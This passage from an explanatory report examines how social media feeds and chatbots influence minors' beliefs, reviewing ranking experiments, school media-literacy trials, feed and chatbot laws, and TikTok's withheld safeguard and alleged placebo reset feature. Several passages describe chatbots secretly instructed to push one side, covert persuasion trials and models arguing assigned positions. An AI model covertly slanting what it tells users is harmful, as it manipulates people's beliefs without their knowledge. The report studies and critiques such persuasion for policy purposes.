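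Jason Burton and colleagues tested this idea with 1,000 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, as described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Another 500 people had already rated 72 short posts. The participants stated their beliefs on six topics, read feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. Ranking by approval from the reader's own side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, although readers found those feeds more insightful. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. A different ranking, which favoured posts expected to improve the group's factual judgements, made those judgements more accurate.

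An experiment with three posts and an immediate survey can't show what happens in ordinary use. The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues is a harder test. It found a small reduction in hostility between parties, averaged across five quite different rankings. The ranking closest to bridging replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, but on its own it did not detectably reduce polarisation. The ranking that favoured compassion and reasoning over insults did, as did the one that added reliable news. Each ranking had only about 1,400 users, so the experiment doesn't show that bridging fails, but it is weaker evidence for bridging than the average result alone would be.

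The new rankings barely changed how much people used the platforms. Daily use rose by about 20 seconds on X and fell by about as much on Facebook. But participants reported more negative experiences on social media, which might lead a company to drop such a ranking or a teenager to switch it off.

Approval from both sides also does not show that a post is true. A bridging feed could rank an accurate post low because one party dislikes it, and it offers little help with content about diets or self-harm, where audiences do not divide along party lines.

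### Lessons in school

The strongest evidence on minors comes from a trial in the Indian state of Bihar. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues tested a four-month classroom course on health misinformation with about 13,500 pupils across 583 villages. Pupils assigned to the course became better at telling true information from false and relied less on unreliable sources. Four months after the course, these gains remained and also extended to political misinformation. The pupils' parents improved too.

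This course made pupils more discerning, not just more suspicious, and the benefit lasted much longer than any effect measured in the chatbot experiments above. But the course took months to teach, and pupils in rural Bihar may use media quite differently from teenagers who spend hours a day on TikTok. The trial tested how pupils judged claims but did not test whether a slanted feed would change their opinions.

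Prebunking is a quicker approach that shows people a manipulation technique, such as quoting a fake expert, before they meet it in real content. An older review of many experiments, which Smith and colleagues cite, found that prebunking and simple forewarnings increase resistance to persuasion by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. In *The Fake News Game* (2019), Roozenbeek and van der Linden tested a classroom version with 95 Dutch pupils aged 16 to 19. Pupils who played a game in which they produced misleading news rated a fake article as less reliable than other pupils did.

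Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with two prebunking games, which are meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. They found that players became more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones. Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of one such game lasted three months when they tested players repeatedly, but wore off within about two months when they did not. A school would probably have to repeat the exercise and include true stories in it.

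*How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (2022) found that a forewarning and marked phrases helped readers notice slanted reporting but left their opinions largely unchanged. The article's slant had no detectable effect on opinions either, so the study could not show whether noticing bias helps readers resist it.

### Who has to act, and what if the slant is hidden?

The table shows who would have to introduce each measure and how well it would work against a slant that the user can't see.

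| Measure | Who has to act | Against a hidden slant |
|---|---|---|
| General warning about persuasion | Model developer or school | Could help, as nobody needs to know the slant |
| Disclosure of a chatbot's instructions | Whoever runs the chatbot | Works only if they are honest |
| Flags on manipulative replies | Model developer | Works only with access to the chatbot's plans |
| Instruction to use only accurate information | Model developer | Reduces falsehoods, but not one-sided selection |
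| Sliders for the feed | Platform and user | Works only if the platform labels posts fairly |
| Bridging-based ranking | Platform | Could reduce a partisan lean, if the owner wants to |
| Media literacy course | School | Helps with false claims, less with omissions |

The largest reductions came from measures that revealed the chatbot's instructions or plans. But the people best able to provide this information have a reason to hide it. Users can't check whether a disclosure is accurate, though an outside auditor could.

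General warnings and lessons avoid this problem, but the evidence that they work against a hidden slant is indirect. Orchinik and Rand gave their warning just before a chatbot argued at length. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, the chatbot raised its argument only when the subject came up. A warning may not protect a student against a slanted sentence in a homework answer two months later.

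A direct test would give 18- and 19-year-olds either a slanted chatbot or an accurate one for several weeks, and warn a random half of each group. It would show whether the warning still worked after the first day, and whether those who received it still accepted accurate corrections.

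## Laws and company rules for feeds and chatbots used by minors

Many safeguards are voluntary for platforms and AI developers, and a company that earns money from engagement may have little reason to adopt them, so lawmakers have begun to require some. Their rules mostly target harmful content, compulsive use or loss of privacy, but a rule that changes a feed may also change its influence on beliefs. The table shows the status of the main rules in December 2026.

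| Rule | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Large platforms must offer feeds without profiling and assess risks to minors and elections |
| UK Online Safety Act | Children's duties in force since July 2025 | Platforms must keep the most harmful content out of children's feeds |
| California SB 976 | Feed rules enforceable; companies have appealed | Personalised feeds for minors need a parent's consent |
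| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Starts 25 January 2027 | Personalised feeds for minors need a parent's consent |
| California AB 1709 | Signed September 2026; companies have sued | Platforms must drop "addictive" features for under-16s or exclude them |
| Australian minimum age | In force since December 2025 | Major platforms must keep under-16s from holding accounts |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Bans harmful manipulation by AI |
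| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots need reminders and a self-harm protocol |

### Limits on ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must offer a version of each recommender system that works without profiling (using a person's data to predict their interests or behaviour). Users have to select this version themselves. The platforms must also assess every year whether their services create serious risks for minors, mental health, elections or public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

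In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Act. They advise platforms to rank minors' feeds more by what users say they want and less by how they behave, to let minors reset their recommendations, and to switch off autoplay by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform is meeting its duty to minors. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reports that the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 and Meta in July 2026 over addictive design. A case more closely related to belief began in December 2024, when the Commission opened proceedings into whether TikTok had done enough to stop outsiders manipulating its recommender system during Romania's presidential election.

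Britain's Online Safety Act focuses on particular kinds of content. Under Ofcom's codes, platforms whose recommender systems pose a risk to children must filter out pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These platforms must also exclude bullying, hateful and violent content or make it much less prominent. A video that tells boys men should earn the money and women should raise the children would probably fall outside these categories, so the codes wouldn't limit how many such videos appear in a child's feed.

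California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing an "addictive feed" to users they know are minors without a parent's consent. The law defines an addictive feed, with some exceptions, as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device. Even with consent, minors can use such a feed for only one hour a day unless a parent changes the limit. From 1 January 2027, platforms will also have to follow state rules for determining which users are minors.

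New York's similar SAFE for Kids Act covers platforms where users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. Net Influencer reports that, without a parent's consent, users under 18 will by default see only posts from accounts they follow or select, in a set order such as newest first, and that platforms that break the rules risk fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Minors in both states can still search for any video.

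If a platform's owner secretly raised the ranking of every video against rent control, California's law wouldn't prevent a 14-year-old from receiving those videos, because the boost uses no information about her. The EU's feed without profiling wouldn't prevent it either, for the same reason. New York's default feed would block most of the extra videos, since it shows only posts from accounts she chose.

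In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed political attitudes, but switching it off had no detectable effect. If that pattern holds for teenagers, these laws will do more for a 13-year-old opening a first account than for a 16-year-old who has spent three years following accounts that an algorithm suggested. The new user will still need to find accounts to follow, and New York's definition covers recommended media but is less clear about suggested accounts.

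### Minimum ages and bans on features

Australia requires platforms including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. *AB 1709* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the law led platforms to close 4.7 million accounts held by 2.5 million users.

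That is nearly two accounts per user, so some were probably duplicates or rarely used. The figure shows that companies acted, but not how many children stopped watching. A 14-year-old can open a new account with a false age, borrow an older sister's, or watch some videos without logging in. Records of how long children spend on each app would be better evidence.

California considered a similar ban. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says it worked with lawmakers to turn AB 1709 from a complete ban into limits on design. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 requires companies either to stop offering "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay to under-16s or to keep those users off their platforms, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, argues that the law defines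 these features so broadly that it amounts to a ban. That will depend on whether companies think it worthwhile to build a version without them for under-16s. On 4 November, Meta, Google and TikTok sued to stop the law, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*.

A minimum age of 16 fits poorly with the evidence on when beliefs change. If the impressionable years hypothesis is right, a ban that ends at 16 delays a teenager's first algorithmic feed until just before attitudes are most open to change. The ban could still protect attitudes that form earlier, and a 16-year-old may know more about politics and advertising than a 13-year-old. No experiment directly supports either argument.

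### What Europe's ban on manipulative AI covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulation through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, even without deception. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Using a manipulative technique is illegal only if three other conditions are met. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Finally, this must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has fewer conditions, but it also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

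Suppose a company secretly instructs its chatbot to argue against rent control, and the chatbot gives a 16-year-old girl true but one-sided information. A regulator could argue that hiding the aim is deceptive. But the Act covers behaviour and decisions, and the girl may change only her opinion. If she joins a campaign against rent control, the regulator would still have to show significant harm, and taking either side in a legitimate debate is hard to call harm.

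A violation would also be hard to prove. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, the chatbot moved answers by about 1 percentage point, so nobody could tell which users would have answered differently without it. The Act also covers groups, so a regulator might be able to rely on an average effect, but it would still need to show harm. A chatbot that steered an anxious 14-year-old towards extreme dieting would fall much more clearly under the ban.

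The Act also classes AI intended to influence elections or people's voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. A campaign's persuasion chatbot could fall into this class, but a general chatbot that picked up a political lean from its training data would not, because nobody intended it for that purpose. The Act also requires that people know when they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label disclosing this did not reduce persuasion.

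### Chatbot laws and developers' own rules

American chatbot laws deal mainly with self-harm and dependence. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to AP's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Companies must also have a protocol for preventing self-harm content and referring users in danger to crisis services.

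A second, stricter law, signed in September 2026, sets time limits for minors and requires mental health resources and safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. California named the law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. CalMatters also reports a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s.

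These laws may protect young people from one narrow kind of false belief. If a distressed 15-year-old says nobody cares about her and a companion chatbot agrees, it can reinforce a false and dangerous belief, and a safety plan might interrupt that. But a chatbot could follow every rule and still give her one-sided answers about immigration when she asks for help with homework.

Developers also set their own rules. OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over and introduced parental controls in September 2025. That December it added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support from people offline. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. Character.AI, a companion service, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in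 November 2025.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy bans political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's September 2025 policy is narrower: it bans election deception and voter targeting but leaves more room for ordinary political argument. These policies restrict customers, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments they did little to restrain the models, which argued for their assigned side almost every time. In its 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI also told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. That principle covers hidden slant, but users have no practical way to check whether a model follows it.

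### The safety feature TikTok held back

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness. It said that one such video might be harmless but many in a row could be a problem (Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) quotes the announcement). TikTok did not announce that some users would go without the protection.

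This became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential TikTok document from 2023. TikTok had switched the safeguard off for 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, who served as a control group (Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*). According to the document, TikTok weighed safety against its ability to measure the safeguard's effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

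One member of the control group was a 16-year-old boy in New York State, whom TikTok's software selected at random in January 2022. He died by suicide the following month. TikTok internally reviewed the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. It found that 73% contained themes such as sadness or personal struggles and nearly 10% broke its own policies, according to a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026).

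Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal sent the letter to TikTok on 19 August. Among their 13 questions, they asked how many minors were in each group, whether TikTok had considered excluding them, and whether it had assessed the risk beforehand. They also asked which executives knew, what the experiment had found, and whether similar tests on minors were still running. They gave the company until 1 September to answer.

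TikTok told Businessweek that it was deeply committed to users' safety, especially teenagers'. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that the company later confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. TikTok added that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in practice.

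This defence has some merit. A control group is the best way to find out whether a safeguard works, and an untested safeguard can backfire, as the Chinese app's bedtime reminders did. But TikTok could have tested the feature on adults first, or given minors in the control group some other protection. It could also have set a rule for ending the test early if harmful viewing rose. Since the document gives the effect on daily use as a reason for the test, the test's purpose was at least partly commercial.

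The senators asked for a comparison of everyone in the two groups, which could show whether the safeguard reduced harmful viewing on average. The boy's viewing history can't show whether the safeguard would have changed what happened to him.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has since accused TikTok of also testing a placebo version of Algo Refresh, a feature that was supposed to reset a user's recommendations. According to the state's lawsuit, in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including minors, a version that did nothing, then compared their time on the app and the effect on advertising revenue (Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). A product manager had objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users transparency and control. The lawsuit also alleges that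 even the working version changed recommendations only temporarily. TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims.

If the allegation is true, a 15-year-old who wanted to stop seeing videos about dieting could have pressed the reset button, seen no change and concluded that the videos reflected her own interests. So if a law requires a reset button or a feed without profiling, someone outside the company needs to check that it works.

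### Why outsiders want access to data and experiments

Platforms can already run the experiments that academics can't. With 15 million users in one group and about 135 million in the other, TikTok could have detected a difference of 0.0005 standard deviations in anything it records for every user. It would also have had to survey users to measure their beliefs, but 10,000 from each group would have been enough to detect an effect a quarter the size of the effect on X.

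The public usually learns about such tests by accident. The 2023 document emerged in litigation under a court-ordered seal, and New York's claims became public only after a judge unsealed them. An unsealed court filing also prompted senators to ask Meta why it had delayed making young users' accounts private by default, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz Lead Letter Demanding Answers From Meta* (2026), from Senator Britt's office.

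The Digital Services Act gives researchers a more regular route to company data. Those studying serious risks in the EU can apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and data security and can then require a large platform to share internal data. The Commission's 2025 rules for this process include the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature, among the data that researchers might request. The Commission has also enforced access to public data, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

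Access to existing data won't answer every question, because the Act does not give researchers a general right to make a platform run a new experiment, and a company that never measured beliefs has no such results to share. Access also creates a privacy risk, since teenagers' viewing histories can reveal their health, sexuality or politics. Researchers could reduce this risk by analysing the records on secure computers and taking away only group averages.

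Auditing chatbots requires a different kind of access, because conversations are private and each user gets different answers. An auditor could ask a model thousands of questions and inspect its hidden instructions. California passed two bills in September 2026 that set standards for independent AI auditors, but standards alone don't require companies to give auditors access.

### How well the rules fit the evidence

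The rules match the evidence most closely on self-harm content. Audits have repeatedly found self-harm videos in the feeds of accounts posing as 13-year-olds, and the British duties and TikTok's clustering safeguard address that directly. For political beliefs, most rules work only indirectly, by reducing how much a minor sees or how closely the feed matches earlier viewing.

Time limits may therefore protect sleep more than beliefs. In the earlier model of a feed with a fixed lean, cutting the number of videos from 100 to 50 reduces the shift in opinion by only about a quarter. Halving exposure would also reduce the shift by less than half in any other process where each repetition has less effect than the one before.

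Lawsuits have led to similar measures. CalMatters reports that Meta agreed, in a settlement with states, to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop notifications during school hours. It puts the settlement at up to $17 billion, while Claims Journal puts it at up to $18 billion. TikTok settled with Alabama in September 2026 for up to $300 million and promised changes for teenagers there. From January 2027, another California law will require addictive platforms to show minors mental health warnings, according to Ungovr (2026). None of these measures would reveal whether a feed favours one political party.

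Pending federal bills have the same focus. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use. A Senate committee approved it in August 2026. The House had passed a version in June without that duty, which its drafters had removed because of concerns about free speech.

Nearly all these rules also stop applying at 18. A 19-year-old gets no parental controls or default chronological feed, although the evidence that attitudes are unusually open to change is strongest for early adulthood. Young adults in the EU can switch to a feed that doesn't use profiling, but they have to find the setting themselves.

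### Is a ranked feed protected speech?

Platforms argue that choosing and ordering posts is a form of expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of articles, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution therefore protects it. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila rejected this argument in a preliminary ruling on SB 976. According to PPC Land, he reasoned by dividing a recommender system into two stages.

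In the first stage, the platform removes content that breaks its rules. This stage is expressive because people made moral judgements when they wrote those rules. In the second stage, software ranks the remaining videos by predicted engagement. Davila held that this ranking conveys no message of the platform's own because the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests, and that a decision to maximise engagement doesn't make it speech.

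The companies also argued that minors have a right to receive information. Davila replied that the law removes nothing from the platforms and that minors can still search for whatever they want. The companies' objection is stronger against an outright ban on accounts. In its letter on AB 1709, EPIC (2026) points out that users have a right to see almost all the information that platforms host.

Davila again refused to pause the law later in August (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). The companies took their case to an appeals court in September (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

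If higher courts accept Davila's reasoning, American states will find it easier to regulate slant that is a by-product of engagement ranking than slant an owner chose. A rule that limits engagement ranking for everyone doesn't restrict any particular message. But an owner who tells engineers to promote one party is expressing a view. A law against that would look much more like censorship, so the slant that most resembles deliberate manipulation could have the strongest constitutional protection.

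### The burden of checking everyone's age

A platform can't treat minors differently without knowing which users are minors, so adults have to go through age checks as well. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objects in its statement *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that every user will have to hand over sensitive information, which hackers could steal and others could use to track people.

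Age-check errors add to the burden. Suppose a platform has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and its age check misclassifies 5% of each group. The check would treat 45,000 adults as minors and 5,000 minors as adults. The misclassified adults would then have to appeal or accept the restricted feed.

New York's rules address part of this objection. Platforms must offer at least one way to check age that does not require a government ID, and every method must pass yearly tests of accuracy, security and data deletion. From January 2027, California will require devices to signal a user's age range, so people could avoid proving their age to every app. Data breaches remain possible under both approaches, and a check strict enough to catch most 15-year-olds will probably inconvenience many 19-year-olds.

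New York's restrictions on feeds are milder than a ban, since adults mistaken for minors by the software can still use the platform. NetChoice also objects that no platform can measure the 20% threshold in advance. This is a real problem for a small service near the threshold but hardly affects TikTok.

### Who decides which influence is acceptable?

A law against "harmful influence on young people's beliefs" would need someone to define "harmful". One government might apply it to climate denial and the next to climate activism. In March 2026 a US federal appeals court found that a related law, California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, was probably too vague in its limits on data use and on manipulative designs known as dark patterns (Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026)). The limits on data use relied partly on whether a practice was "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being,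 and a ban on harmful influence on beliefs would be even vaguer.

The United States has acted at least once on a fear of political influence. Many in Congress worried that the Chinese government could use TikTok's algorithm to shape American opinion, and a 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up its US business. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), ByteDance agreed in January 2026 to license the algorithm to a new company, mostly under American ownership. The office argues that the arrangement leaves the new company too closely tied to ByteDance. The change of ownership affects only who could slant the feed, and would not stop the new owners from favouring an American political party.

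Governments can regulate how platforms exert influence without judging opinions. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. A deliberate boost for any political party would presumably count as a main parameter. A similar rule for chatbots could require companies to disclose any instruction to favour a side. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, this kind of disclosure halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. A company that wanted to hide its slant would have to lie to a regulator that could demand its internal instructions.
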